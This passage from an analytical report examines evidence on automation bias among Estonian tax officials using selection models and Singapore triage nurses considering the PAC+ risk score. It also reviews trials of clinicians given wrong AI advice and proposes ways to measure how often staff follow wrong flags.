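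The University of Antwerp classes the ratings as machine learning, although fixed rules could handle some of the comparisons, such as checking whether a return was late. A company's managers decide how to respond to its rating. A firm with a green rating might stop checking its own returns, which would be over-reliance by the firm. Officials would be over-relying on the rating if they saw it when they opened an audit and gave it more weight than the documents.

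The table shows where automation bias could arise in each system.

| System | Method | Who decides | Where an official could over-rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income tax refunds | Fixed rules | Software grants; an official decides the rest | Claims the system didn't accept |
| VAT registration, repayments, instalment plans | Apparently fixed rules | Software | Challenges to a decision |
| VAT refund selection | Machine learning | Official, for selected claims | Flagged and unflagged claims |
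| Labour tax selection | Machine learning with fixed rules | Official | Flagged and unflagged firms |
| Network models | AI, possibly with fixed rules | Official | Links between firms and people |
| Customs X-ray | Machine learning | Customs officer | Images marked suspicious or clear |
| Language models | Machine learning | Taxpayer, or the employee using them | Drafts and summaries |
| Tax behaviour ratings | Described as machine learning | The firm | Audits, if officials consult the rating |

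### Why an audit called automated decisions uncommon

The long list of automatic acts seems to contradict a November 2024 audit from Estonia's Gender Equality and Equal Treatment Commissioner's Office. EquiTech, a project funded by the European Commission to prevent discrimination in automated public services, published the audit as *Report on auditing discrimination and bias within Estonian public sector ADM systems* (2024). The report calls automated decision-making (ADM) "relatively uncommon" in Estonia, but its next paragraph names tax administration as a field where the law allows automatic decisions.

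Most of the conflict comes from two meanings of "automated". The EquiTech audit uses "automated administrative decision" for any decision that officials prepare or make using automation, including simple rules. Its example is the land tax statement, which a computer produces entirely from set rules. It calls a decision made with the help of AI "algorithmic". The audit also describes systems, much like FIDEK, that either grant a tax refund themselves or pass the claim to an official.

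Rule-based decisions are routine in Estonian tax work, and fully automated AI decisions are rare or absent. In *Towards fair AI in Estonia's public service*, a study connected with the same project, Joamets (2025) writes that no state service relies entirely on AI-based decisions and that a person takes part in every final decision. The second claim can be true only if she means AI-based decisions, because the tax board grants refunds without an official. The National Audit Office also distinguishes the two, classifying a system that has fixed inputs and outputs and cannot adapt as automation, not AI.

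The audit's wording adds to the confusion. It defines "ADM" broadly, to include AI systems that aren't fully automated. It also counts more than 140 uses of AI in the public sector, and many of these would fit that definition, so such systems would be fairly common. The remark about rarity must therefore refer to something narrower.

Legal scholars and auditors also count different things. Nyman-Metcalf lists the kinds of decision that the law lets a computer issue, while an auditor may count AI projects. An old rule-based system can issue a huge number of decisions without adding to the second count. Outside taxation, the unemployment insurance fund has automatically granted benefits since 2019 and automatically rejected some applications since February 2023.

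None of this is evidence about over-reliance. The statement that a person takes part in every AI-based decision describes the situation in which automation bias can occur. The EquiTech audit examined Bürokratt, automatic border gates and a tool that estimates jobseekers' prospects. The tax board uses Bürokratt, but the audit did not cover the board's fraud models.

### The thesis that asserts over-reliance

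The most direct claim of over-reliance comes from a master's thesis, *AI-driven public administration* (Dobërdolani, 2025), which compares Estonia with Singapore and states that over-reliance on AI occurs in Estonian public administration. The only figures it gives for taxation are from 2022, when AI reportedly selected 15 percent of tax returns and "8 of them" proved to be false positives that people had to correct.

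This is ambiguous. It might mean that 8% of all returns were false positives, which would make more than half of the flags wrong. It might also mean that 8% of the flagged returns were false positives, which would make the model very accurate, or that eight returns were false positives.

The larger problem is that Dobërdolani credits the figure to a 2019 article by Toots, which cannot contain a result for 2022. The article, listed in the thesis's bibliography as *Why e-participation systems fail*, is about Osale.ee, an Estonian website for public participation. Dobërdolani also cites it for a 10% fall in errors since 2020, for shorter court backlogs thanks to AI used since 2020, and for higher diagnostic error rates among Russian speakers.

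The thesis also suggests that tax officials may treat AI fraud alerts as absolute and give them more weight than the circumstances of the case. This would be automation bias, but the cited source is unlikely to contain evidence of it. The source is a 2010 article on patients' opportunities in the Estonian electronic health record system, and the University of Antwerp dates the tax board's experiments with machine learning to 2017.

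The 2022 figure may have a real source that the thesis does not name. The figure can't serve as evidence until someone finds that source.

Even if the figure were genuine, it would not support the conclusion. An official who corrects a false positive has rightly overridden the system. If officials corrected every false positive in 2022, they made no commission errors on those returns, however many there were. To show over-reliance, Dobërdolani would have needed the number of false positives that officials failed to correct even though the file showed that the return was sound.

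The method could not have produced that number. Dobërdolani used only secondary sources (government documents, academic literature and media reports) and sorted them by theme without formal coding, citing limited time and access. Dobërdolani acknowledges that this approach may miss how automation bias shows up in everyday life, and recommends interviewing or surveying officials and citizens in future.

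That recommendation is sensible but incomplete. Officials could explain how they use flags and whether managers question them for dismissing one, but, as with Snow's interviews, they couldn't report what they had failed to check. Records of individual decisions would be more useful.

### What auditors and regulators have checked

The National Audit Office compiled its overview to find out how many AI systems public bodies use and what stops them from building more, not to test whether officials over-rely on them. The auditors sent a questionnaire to 58 organisations, and 48 replied. Twenty, including the tax board, had created AI systems, and fewer than 30 systems were in active use.

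Of those 20 organisations, 80% named better decisions as a benefit of AI, and 95% named a lighter workload for staff. These answers are opinions. An organisation could believe that its decisions had improved while its officials were following wrong flags, because a wrongly refused claim looks like a success until somebody rechecks it.

The auditors did find a possible source of wrong flags. Of the 48 organisations, 80% rated the quality of their own data as only satisfactory or poor. The figure covers very different public bodies, so it does not show that the tax board's data are bad. Bad data would give officials more chances to make commission errors, but would not prove over-reliance, because officials might catch every wrong flag.

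The overview was part of a joint audit by twelve European audit institutions, due for completion in early 2026. Its stated aim was to assess how ready governments are to adopt AI, which auditors can do without observing how officials respond to flags. Estonian courts have also considered automated decisions, but those cases were about whether the decisions were lawful and who was responsible for them.

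Kirss (2024), head of cooperation at the data protection authority, wrote to a German counterpart that the authority had no specific information or materials on the tax office's use of AI. This is hard to reconcile with Dobërdolani's statement that the same authority has reduced errors by training officials to question AI results. The authority might provide such training without knowing much about the tax systems, but it could not have measured a fall in their users' errors without information on those systems.

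No public audit, court ruling or study reports how often Estonian tax officials override automated outputs or how often they follow wrong ones. It is therefore unknown whether officials over-rely on these systems or use them well.

### What the published figures can and cannot show

SAS, a company that sells data analysis software, quotes the board's deputy director general, Egon Veermäe, as saying that the board correctly targets fraud or mistakes in 80–90% of the filings it audits. This figure is a hit rate, the share of audits that find something wrong.

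If the selection software is responsible for a high hit rate, it is reasonable for officials to trust a flag when nothing in the file contradicts it. And if 10–20% of audits find nothing, auditors aren't blindly accepting every selection. But the hit rate is based on the auditors' own findings, so any sound filing they wrongly judged to be faulty counts as a hit.

The VAT figures have the same limitation. In 2024 the board found over 1,270 errors in refund claims, worth €28 million in total, or about €22,000 on average. The figures do not show how many claims the model flagged, how many flags officials dismissed or how many companies later won a challenge.

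If two hypothetical tax offices each flagged 1,500 refund claims and reported 1,270 errors, both would have a hit rate of about 85%, in the middle of the range that Veermäe gave.

| | Careful office | Deferential office |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged claims | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Flagged claims that are really faulty | 1,270 | 1,000 |
| Flagged claims that are really sound | 230 | 500 |
| Sound claims that officials clear | 230 | 230 |
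| Sound claims that officials treat as faulty | 0 | 270 |
| Errors the office reports | 1,270 | 1,270 |
| Reported hit rate | 85% | 85% |

The careful office makes no commission errors, while officials in the deferential office accept more than half of the false flags they receive. The two offices would still publish identical results, and each would have 230 overrides. An outsider could tell them apart only by learning which of the 1,270 reported errors were real.

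Companies' complaints would reveal some of the mistakes, and Estonian procedure gives companies a fair chance to complain. During an audit, the taxpayer can normally inspect the material the auditor has collected at each stage, which helps get contrary evidence into the file before the decision. This process works best for a company that has an accountant and enough money at stake to make arguing worthwhile.

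Many disputes are probably too small for that. VATupdate reports that unjustified deductions on transactions under €1,000 were a frequent problem in 2024, and that most companies corrected their errors voluntarily after the board contacted them. Most of these corrections may well have been right. But a small firm could give up a valid deduction because disputing it would cost more than it was worth. The board would then record a correction, just as it would if the flag had been right, without any official having issued a refusal.

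Omission errors are even harder to detect. The board estimates that about 19,500 companies cause a VAT loss of €94 million a year, and it reviewed the returns of around 11,000 companies in 2024. The gap doesn't prove that officials trusted the absence of a flag, because the board may have lacked the staff to review more companies, or the companies it missed may have looked sound to anyone who checked. The estimate also doesn't show how many of the 11,000 companies reviewed were among the 19,500.

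### What the tax board would need to publish

For each selection model, the board could start with a yearly table of how many cases the model scored, how many it flagged and what officials decided about them. The table should separate refusals from voluntary corrections and show how many decisions the board or a court later reversed. A tax authority needs most of these counts for its own management. They would show how often officials overrode the model, but not whether they were right to do so.

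To find out whether officials over-rely on automated flags, the board would need to recheck a random sample of closed cases. Experienced officials could examine perhaps 300 flagged claims without seeing the flag or the original decision. If they found 60 of the claims sound, and the first official had refused 20 of those, then an estimated one in three falsely flagged claims would have been wrongly refused. The recheckers should also record whether the file contained evidence against the flag at the time of the original decision, since a wrong refusal counts as automation bias only if it did.

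Finding omission errors would require a second sample, drawn from unflagged claims. This sample would have to be larger, since most unflagged claims are presumably sound. It would also give the board a better estimate of how much fraud the model misses, which is useful whatever officials do.

Neither sample would show whether the flag caused the mistake. That requires a comparison group, so the board could give officials a mixture of flagged and unflagged claims and hide the flags from half of the officials. The unflagged claims are necessary because officials who receive only suspicious files will soon guess that all of them were flagged. The trial should use closed cases so that no taxpayer loses a refund because of it.

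Estonia may be unusually well placed to learn why officials make such mistakes. Its public databases exchange information through a system called X-Road, and Nyman-Metcalf explains that each access leaves a trace showing who looked at what and when. If the board can match these traces to its decisions, it could see whether an official checked the relevant register before accepting a flag. An official who saw a record that contradicted the flag and still followed it needs different help from one who never opened the record. The traces would be less useful for invoices and letters in the board's own files, unless the board logs access to those too.

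A yearly override rate would be of very little use to fraudsters, although the board might cite fraud as a reason not to publish such figures. The risk of fraud is a good reason to keep the model's criteria and thresholds secret. Tax secrecy is a weaker objection to publishing the figures, because it protects information about individual taxpayers, and totals for thousands of claims need not identify anyone.

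The European Commission's *Preparing an artificial intelligence (AI) strategy for the Estonian revenue authority* describes a project, supported from 2021, to explore "human-centric" AI at Estonia's tax board and draw up a strategic framework. Skatteministeriet's *Skatteforvaltningens brug af kunstig intelligens* (2025) is the Danish tax ministry's annual account of how its tax administration uses AI. Estonia could publish its figures in a similar annual report, provided that it covered what officials do with the flags as well as what the software does.

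## Do Singapore's triage staff over-rely on AI?

Nobody has shown that Singapore's triage nurses over-rely on AI, and they may not have had AI tools to rely on. The best-known tool for them is PAC+, which combines a nurse's judgement with a computed risk of death. It was still a research project in January 2025, and no hospital appears to have announced using it since. Researchers have published the full points table for the risk score inside PAC+, so readers can work out where a nurse could go wrong if a hospital adopted PAC+. Estonia's tax board, by contrast, already uses its selection models but publishes very little about them.

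### How a nurse sorts patients

A patient at a public emergency department registers and then sees a triage nurse. The nurse asks about the problem, measures vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure, and watches for warning signs such as confusion or severe pain. The nurse then chooses one of four levels on the Patient Acuity Category Scale (PACS), which every emergency department in Singapore uses.

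P1 patients have a life-threatening condition and need immediate attention. P2 patients are seriously ill but stable, and usually can't walk. P3 patients can walk, have mild to moderate symptoms and can safely wait. P4 patients aren't emergencies, and a family doctor could treat most of them.

The scale sorts patients by symptoms and sets no strict limits for vital signs, according to *Prediction of cardiac arrest in critically ill patients*, a study at Singapore General Hospital (SGH). A pulse of 120 doesn't automatically put someone in P1, so the nurse has to judge what it means for that patient, and her experience affects the result. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for Duke-NUS Medical School, Chia reports that most patients end up in P2, which can lead to long waits.

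A category that holds most of the patients does little to help doctors decide whom to see next. *Triage allocation falls short of meeting care needs of older adults* (Padilla, 2026) describes a Singapore study in which older adults stayed longer in the emergency department than younger adults in the same category and were more likely to need admission. The nurses may still have prioritised them correctly, since a patient can need a long stay without needing a doctor urgently. Still, it is understandable that researchers wanted a second, more objective measure.

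### How the risk score works

The Score for Emergency Risk Prediction (SERP) estimates how likely a patient is to die soon after an emergency admission. Xie, Ong and colleagues built it from Singapore General Hospital's records (*Development and Assessment of an Interpretable Machine Learning Triage Tool*, 2021). They made separate versions for deaths within 2, 7 and 30 days, and the 30-day version performed best overall.

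The researchers used AutoScore, a program that combines machine learning with logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of an outcome. They started with 26 facts that a hospital could know before admission, and AutoScore picked out those that best separated patients who died from patients who survived. The researchers then plotted accuracy against the number of facts used, and stopped at six for the 30-day version because adding more barely improved accuracy. Each fact is worth a number of points that depends on the range it falls in, and the score is the total of these points.

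| Input | Points in the 30-day version |
|---|---|
| Age | Under 30: 0; 30–49: 8; 50–79: 14; 80 or over: 19 |
| Heartbeats per minute | Under 60: 1; 60–69: 0; 70–94: 2; 95–109: 6; 110 or over: 9 |
| Breaths per minute | Under 16: 8; 16–19: 0; 20 or over: 6 |
| Systolic blood pressure (the upper figure) | Under 100: 8; 100–114: 5; 115–149: 2; 150 or over: 0 |
| Diastolic blood pressure (the lower figure) | Under 50: 3; 50–94: 0; 95 or over: 2 |
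| Cancer history | None: 0; local tumour, leukaemia or lymphoma: 6; cancer that has spread: 14 |

The highest possible total is about 60, although Chia describes a scale from 0 to 100. A nurse could add up the points by hand and see from the table why a score is high. Some of the scoring is odd. For example, someone who takes 15 breaths a minute, which is normal for a resting adult, gets more points than someone who takes 30.

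The team built the score on 224,666 admissions from 2009 to 2015, used another 56,167 from the same years to choose between candidate versions, and tested it on 42,676 admissions from 2016. Testing on a later year makes sense because a hospital would also apply the score to patients who came after those in the data.

They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

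| Score | AUC, death within 2 days | AUC, death within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| SERP, 30-day version | 0.821 | 0.823 |
| National Early Warning Score | 0.803 | 0.711 |
| PACS | 0.796 | 0.680 |
| Cardiac Arrest Risk Triage score | 0.779 | 0.700 |
| Modified Early Warning Score | 0.763 | 0.663 |

SERP is clearly better than PACS at predicting deaths within 30 days. Its lead is small for deaths within two days, where the margins of error overlap, and a patient's place in the queue seems most likely to affect these early deaths. PACS was also never meant to predict deaths over the coming month, so a nurse who gives P3 to a comfortable man with advanced cancer has not made a mistake if he dies three weeks later.

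Xie and colleagues expected doctors to consult the score when choosing the level of care for a patient they already planned to admit, which is not how PAC+ uses it. They said the most important unanswered question was whether SERP could improve outcomes in practice.

### What a nurse should infer from a high score

An earlier version of the study, *Score for Emergency Risk Prediction (SERP)* (Xie, Ong and colleagues, 2021), reports how the score performs with a cut-off of 27 points. Of the patients who die, 72.6% score at least 27 (the sensitivity), and of those who survive, 77.8% score less (the specificity). Of the patients who score at least 27, 15.8% die, compared with 2% of those who score less.

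These figures refer to death within 30 days, which was the study's primary outcome. The arithmetic confirms this, because 5.41% of the patients in the test group died within 30 days:

(0.726 × 0.0541) / (0.726 × 0.0541 + 0.222 × 0.9459) ≈ 0.158.

Only 0.7% died within two days, and with that rate the same calculation would give about 2%.

Out of 1,000 admitted patients, about 54 die within a month. The score flags 39 of them, along with 210 patients who survive, and misses the other 15. A nurse who sees a high score should infer that the patient's risk is about three times the average for admitted patients, but that the patient will probably live. She should not read the 72.6% as the patient's chance of dying. The score also doesn't directly measure whether the patient needs a doctor in the next ten minutes.

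People do misread such figures. SGH also uses an AI system called iScreen to find bleeding in brain scans. Its sensitivity is 93.1%, which means it missed 6.9% of the scans that showed bleeding. The Straits Times' *With AI tool, SGH detects brain bleeding from CT scans* instead explains this figure as meaning that 6.9% of the flagged scans were false positives. That proportion can't be calculated from sensitivity alone.

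A triage nurse would also find SERP's flags right less than 15.8% of the time, because the study included only patients whom doctors later admitted. SGH admits about three in ten of its emergency visitors. If 2% of all visitors died within 30 days, and the score separated them from the rest as well as it did in the study, only about 6% of its flags would be right.

In *An external validation study of the Score for Emergency Risk Prediction (SERP)*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2022) applied the score to 285,523 past adult visits to a Korean emergency department. At a setting that caught 7,925 deaths, SERP raised 85,134 alarms, so about 9% of the alarms were right. The Korean triage scale needed 143,382 alarms to catch the same number. Yu and colleagues call SERP superior to other scores, but in their results the Modified Early Warning Score predicted deaths within 30 days equally well.

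### How PAC+ could mislead a nurse

The nurse assigns a PACS level as usual, then uses the PAC+ score to adjust it. *Assessing Risk in Implementing New Artificial Intelligence Triage Tools* (Nord-Bronzyk, Savulescu and colleagues, 2025) describes two models. Under model 1, a score of 26 or more suggests moving the patient up one level, and a lower score suggests moving them down one. Under model 2, a high score suggests moving the patient up, but a low score changes nothing. The nurse makes the final decision under both models.

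Model 1 has no middle range of scores for which it keeps the nurse's choice. It suggests a different category for every patient except P1 patients with high scores and P4 patients with low ones, who are already at the end of the scale. Most admitted patients in the original study scored between 16 and 24, so the usual suggestion would be to move the patient down, toward P4. A nurse who always complied would change most of her own decisions.

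In past records, both models predicted deaths within 30 days better than the nurse's category alone, with AUCs of 0.828 for model 1 and 0.812 for model 2, compared with 0.722 for the category. Yvonne Wong, the medical student who led the project, told Chia that PAC+ could safely move almost half the patients from P1 or P2 to P3 or P4. Since the tool moves people by one level, these must be P2 patients going to P3. This would help a crowded department a lot, because its doctors could concentrate on the sickest people.

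But old records can't show that the move is safe, because the patients in them received P1 or P2 care. If a man with a low score survived because a doctor saw him quickly, he is recorded as a low-risk survivor, and staff who followed PAC+ would have the next man like him wait. Somebody has to observe what happens to such patients when they wait.

Over-reliance is dangerous here because the score leaves out most of what the nurse knows, including the patient's complaint, level of consciousness and pain. The table applies the published points and the rule in model 1 to three invented patients.

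| | Man, 55, sudden weakness on one side | Woman, 25, pale, with severe abdominal pain | Man, 82, sprained wrist, prostate cancer three years ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 14 | 0 | 19 |
| Heart rate | 78: 2 | 125: 9 | 76: 2 |
| Breathing rate | 18: 0 | 24: 6 | 18: 0 |
| Blood pressure | 165/90: 0 | 95/60: 8 | 135/80: 2 |
| Cancer history | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 16 | 23 | 29 |
| Suggestion | Down one level | Down one level | Up one level |

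The first man may be having a stroke, and the woman may be bleeding internally. Yet the tool would suggest making both wait longer and moving the man with the sprained wrist ahead of other patients. The forecasts may be sound, since few 25-year-olds die within a month of visiting a hospital and many more 82-year-olds do. The suggestions are bad because the risk of dying within a month is a poor guide to how quickly these three people need a doctor.

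A nurse who moved the first man down to P3 would make a commission error. The error would also meet the full test for automation bias, because she could refuse the suggestion and his weakness was obvious. The delay could seriously harm him. AsiaOne's *New SGH Emergency-NNI building opens, designed around patients' journeys* (2026) reports that SGH can now assess, scan and treat a stroke patient in as little as 82 minutes, but he would lose the benefit of that speed if he waited a long time in the P3 queue.

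Model 2 would leave him where the nurse put him. It could still lead to omission errors, for example if a nurse hesitating between P1 and P2 took the lack of a flag as reassurance and stopped checking. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues nevertheless prefer model 1, because model 2 puts more people in P1 and may crowd out others who need care. Their concern is reasonable, since wrongly moving a patient up makes others wait longer. But the choice between the models depends heavily on how often nurses would accept a wrong suggestion to move someone down, which nobody has measured.

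### What has happened since 2024

In April 2024, PAC+ was one of nearly 220 project abstracts that staff and students submitted for awards at SGH's annual scientific meeting, according to The Straits Times' *AI model can sort ER patients into those who need immediate treatment* (2024). Duke-NUS had licensed SERP to a spin-off company two months earlier. Chia wrote that a team from SGH's emergency department was "looking to conduct a clinical trial".

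In January 2025 Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues described a proposed first stage, a six-month "silent trial" in which the hospital would calculate the score for arriving patients but not show it to the nurses. No results seem to be public, and it is unclear whether the trial began. AsiaOne's account of SGH's new emergency building in October 2026 covers the resuscitation rooms, the stroke suite and a panic button for staff, but does not mention AI triage. This is weak evidence that the hospital isn't using it, since a reporter could easily have left it out.

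Another tool, aiTriage, has come closer to routine use. It assesses the risk of patients with chest pain, and TrialX (2025), a directory of clinical trials, lists a randomised trial of it at SGH. According to MedPath, the trial's outcomes include the share of patients whom doctors admit and the number who have a serious heart problem within 30 days. These results could show whether aiTriage is useful and safe, but not how often doctors follow it when it is wrong.

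When iScreen, an AI tool at Singapore General Hospital (SGH), detects bleeding on a scan, it texts the neuroradiologist and the patient's doctor, and the neuroradiologist can review that scan first. The share of bleeding cases that took more than an hour to report fell from 14.6% to 5%. Clinicians could over-rely on iScreen by leaving an unflagged scan in the queue even when the patient's symptoms point to a bleed. SGH's published figures don't cover this.

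The Straits Times' *New platform to create AI agents available to all public healthcare professionals* reports that public healthcare staff have also created more than 12,000 AI agents since May 2026 on AgentSea, a government platform. One cardiologist uses his to summarise patients' records, which halves the time he spends on a task that took at least 40 minutes a day. He says he still checks the output, but such self-reports can't show what a person missed.

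### The claim that staff overrode 5% of decisions

According to Dobërdolani's thesis, 5% of AI triage decisions in Singapore needed a human override in 2022. The Ministry of Health, the natural source for such a figure, does not appear to have published one.

The date makes the claim hard to believe. In 2022 SERP was a formula that researchers had tested on old records, and PAC+ did not come to public attention until 2024. aiTriage was approved as a medical device only in November 2022, according to Duke-NUS, and Medical Xpress (2023) reported the plan for a trial the following April. *Two Singapore public healthcare AI applications for national screening programs* (Ta, Goh and colleagues, 2022) describes two AI systems then in everyday use, both for national screening programmes, including one for eye disease in people with diabetes. The 5% might come from a screening system or from a hospital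 tool that nobody described in public, but it can't refer to nurses using PAC+.

Even a genuine figure would not show over-reliance because, like the false positives in Estonia, it would count corrections and leave out any wrong outputs that staff followed. "Needed" might also mean that the tool was wrong in 5% of cases, which would describe its accuracy but not how often anyone stepped in.

### What researchers have asked Singapore's doctors

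The most relevant study of Singapore clinicians is about antibiotics. For *Doctors’ perception on the ethical use of AI-enabled clinical decision support systems*, Huang, Lim and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 doctors at Tan Tock Seng Hospital between October 2022 and January 2023. The interviewers told the doctors about Max, a fictional surgeon whose hospital introduces an AI system that recommends antibiotics and was trained on data from the hospital's past patients.

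In one scenario, Max's patient is a tourist from South India whose infection may come from bacteria that are rare in Singapore. If it does, the system's advice could be wrong for him. Fourteen doctors recognised this only after the interviewer prompted them to think about the system's data, and six never addressed it. The other ten apparently saw the problem unaided.

Two-thirds of the doctors did not spontaneously question advice that had a visible weakness. This is the closest thing to evidence of over-reliance in Singapore, but it does not measure it. Nobody established that the system's recommendation for the tourist was wrong, and the doctors had no real patient to examine or laboratory result to check. Two-thirds of them also had no previous understanding of how such systems work. They might have become more or less alert after using one for a few weeks.

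Another scenario showed less sign of over-reliance. Max has to choose between a broad-spectrum antibiotic, which works against many kinds of bacteria, and a narrower one that the AI recommends, which would help slow the spread of resistant bacteria. Half of the doctors would prescribe the broad-spectrum drug anyway, a third would follow the AI, and the rest did not decide, citing a lack of information about the patient. The scenario had no correct answer, so the half who rejected the advice may have shown either good judgement or algorithm aversion.

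These answers also seem rather unstable. Huang and colleagues quote one doctor, Participant 05, as being uncomfortable with anything but broad-spectrum drugs for blood disease patients, but also as thinking that Max should follow whatever the AI recommends. The doctor may have distinguished between two kinds of patient, or someone may have mislabelled a quotation. Either way, a count of opinions about a fictional surgeon is a weak basis for predicting what doctors will do.

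Twenty-two of the 30 thought the doctor should be liable if a patient got worse after the doctor followed the system's advice. Huang and colleagues expect this to make doctors cautious about trusting AI. One doctor thought the hospital should be responsible instead, because it had told its doctors to use the tool. A clinician with that view might feel safer following the system than departing from it.

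The researchers chose the doctors to get a mix of ranks and specialties, so the percentages aren't estimates for Singapore's doctors as a whole. Nearly all the doctors in the study had also used an older, rule-based antibiotic system. Triage nurses do a different job and have less time for each decision, and no published study appears to have tested how they respond to a wrong risk score.

### Should a hospital run a trial first?

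A commentary in CNA (2023) contrasts two doctors with access to an AI triage score. One uses it to inform her own plan, while the other acts as a "mere technician" and carries out whatever the score implies. Which approach is better depends partly on how the score compares with expert judgement. The commentary also raises the question of whether patients have a right to know the score's role.

Nord-Bronzyk and ten colleagues, two of whom (Marcus Ong and Liu Nan) created SERP, offer a much fuller ethical analysis of the score. The group argues that hospitals should judge AI by the same standard as any other new medical tool. Triage already goes wrong, because nurses work amid noise and interruptions and may feel pressure to empty the waiting room. The group therefore wants hospitals to compare SERP's errors with those patients suffer now, and to count the harm of delaying a useful tool.

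This is a reasonable standard, but the paper's estimate of the risk is less well supported. It infers that a wrong score would do little harm because a nurse always makes the final decision. That holds only if the nurse notices the error. The paper lists automation bias as a threat to patients but has no data on how often it would occur.

It also argues that nurses are more likely to use SERP correctly because they can see how it works. This is plausible. A nurse who looks at the points can tell that the man with the sprained wrist scored 29 largely because of his age and previous cancer, which gives her a good reason to leave him in P3. But she may be too busy to look. The paper estimates that the extra questions for SERP would take less than five minutes per patient. *Modeling Emergency Department crowding* reports about 350 visits a day to the department it studied, so even one extra minute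 per patient would add nearly six hours of work a day.

The most contested part of the paper is its case against a randomised controlled trial before deployment. Its objections are that:

- nurses' judgement is an essential part of triage, so a blinded comparison would not show how they use the score;
- SERP predicts only death, so comparing care based on SERP alone with care based on PACS alone would be misleading;
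- in an emergency, doctors can't easily ask for consent, and Singapore's rules allow them to skip it only if two senior physicians certify the case;
- the trial itself could delay triage, and the sickest patients might be the least likely to consent.

These are good objections to assigning individual patients to SERP or PACS. They apply less to a trial that compares PACS with PAC+ and assigns whole weeks or whole departments at random. Nurses in such a trial would use their judgement in both groups, and staff would not have to randomise each patient on arrival. The trial might still need special approval on consent. ReachMD reports a randomised trial of a risk score in an emergency department elsewhere. Better predictions of death brought no detectable benefit to patients in that trial, but it was too small to settle the matter.

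The paper's alternative is to run the silent trial and, if it goes well, introduce model 1 and keep monitoring the results. The silent trial would show whether SERP predicts deaths among new patients as well as it did among earlier ones, but it could not detect over-reliance because no nurse would see the score.

The paper also warns that later monitoring would miss some errors. If staff withheld scarce treatment from a patient because his score wrongly indicated little chance of survival, he might die, and the prediction would look correct. This is a real danger for a tool used to withhold care from patients judged unlikely to survive. PAC+ instead moves high-scoring patients forward, so a correct warning could look like a false alarm if prompt treatment saved the patient.

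Over-reliance on PAC+ would be unusually easy to study because the nurse chooses a category before she applies the score. A hospital's routine records could therefore capture her judgement both before and after the advice, as most laboratory studies do. Senior clinicians would still need to review a sample of cases without seeing the score, and records from the silent trial could serve as the comparison group.

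## What happens when health staff elsewhere receive wrong AI advice?

In controlled trials, clinicians sometimes follow wrong AI advice, which can make them much less accurate. Most of these trials use written cases or stored images, often with errors that researchers planted. The largest study of an AI triage tool in working hospitals involved real patients, but it doesn't show how often nurses followed a wrong recommendation.

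### A triage tool in three US emergency departments

Taylor and colleagues (2025, *NEJM AI*) used records of 176,648 visits to compare triage before and after three US emergency departments introduced an AI tool. The tool recommends a triage level and the nurse decides, as with PAC+ in Singapore. After the tool was introduced, nurses were better at identifying seriously ill patients, and patients waited less. The improvement was greater among nurses who often agreed with the tool than among those who seldom did.

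Agreeing with a good tool isn't automation bias, so that last result doesn't necessarily support deference. Suppose a tool gives the right level for 90 of 100 patients. One nurse follows all 90 right recommendations and another follows only 65, and each also follows 5 of the 10 wrong ones. If both choose correctly when they override a wrong recommendation, the first nurse gets 95 patients right and the second gets 70, although both make five commission errors.

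The comparison also can't show that agreeing made nurses better at triage. Nobody assigned nurses at random to agree or disagree, so those who agreed most may have been good at triage already and reached the same answers on their own. A before-and-after design has a similar weakness, because staffing, the mix of patients or the number of free beds may have changed at the same time as the software.

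Scott Levin, Ben Steinhart and Jeremiah Hinson, who worked on the study, had a commercial interest in the result. A later economic evaluation, *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026), lists them as affiliated with Danaher, which owns the tool. This is not a reason to dismiss the findings, but a trial by an independent team would be more convincing.

Nurses could plausibly benefit from following such a tool's advice. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* describes a two-month study in seven hospitals, in which more than 500 nurses and an AI model predicted which of nearly 50,000 visits would end in admission. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not significantly improve accuracy. However, we can learn little from an average over 50,000 visits about the few patients for whom the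 model is badly wrong.

### Doctors who received planted errors

Researchers studying how clinicians respond to wrong advice need to know which advice is wrong, and the simplest way is to write the errors themselves. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of this kind in Pakistan. The 44 participating doctors had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional sources.

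Half of the doctors received ChatGPT's recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations, and designed the errors so that trained doctors could spot them. Reading the recommendations was optional, but about 70% of each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while doctors with the altered advice scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. These averages cover all six cases, but the altered advice contained errors in only three. If the errors affected only those three cases, the gap in first-choice diagnoses on them was about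 29 percentage points, twice the overall gap.

This is a large effect, but automation bias may not explain all of it. The comparison group received correct advice on the same three cases. A doctor who couldn't diagnose one of these patients unaided would get the case right with correct advice. With wrong advice, she might reject it and still miss the diagnosis, which would widen the gap between the groups even though she hadn't followed the AI. The trial needed a third group with no AI advice to separate the harm from wrong advice from the loss of correct advice.

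An earlier trial by Jabbour and colleagues did measure clinicians' accuracy without AI. McKnight's Senior Living reports that it was 73.0%, rose by 2.9 points with a standard AI model and fell by 11.3 points with a systematically biased one. Harm from the biased model's advice therefore accounted for about four-fifths of the difference in accuracy between the two. The share may have been different in Pakistan, where ChatGPT's correct answers were probably more helpful, but missing out on that help seems unlikely to explain the whole gap there.

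*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial that repeated the design with 72 doctors and ChatGPT-5.1. Both groups received the planted errors, so the trial tests behavioral nudges as a remedy and doesn't measure the harm from wrong advice.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) fits the definition of automation bias more closely. In its two experiments, an AI system wrongly classified patients into groups, and physicians had information showing that a treatment worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups. The physicians trusted the classification and did not use this information to override it. In the second experiment, they also failed to notice that the treatment had no effect on anyone.

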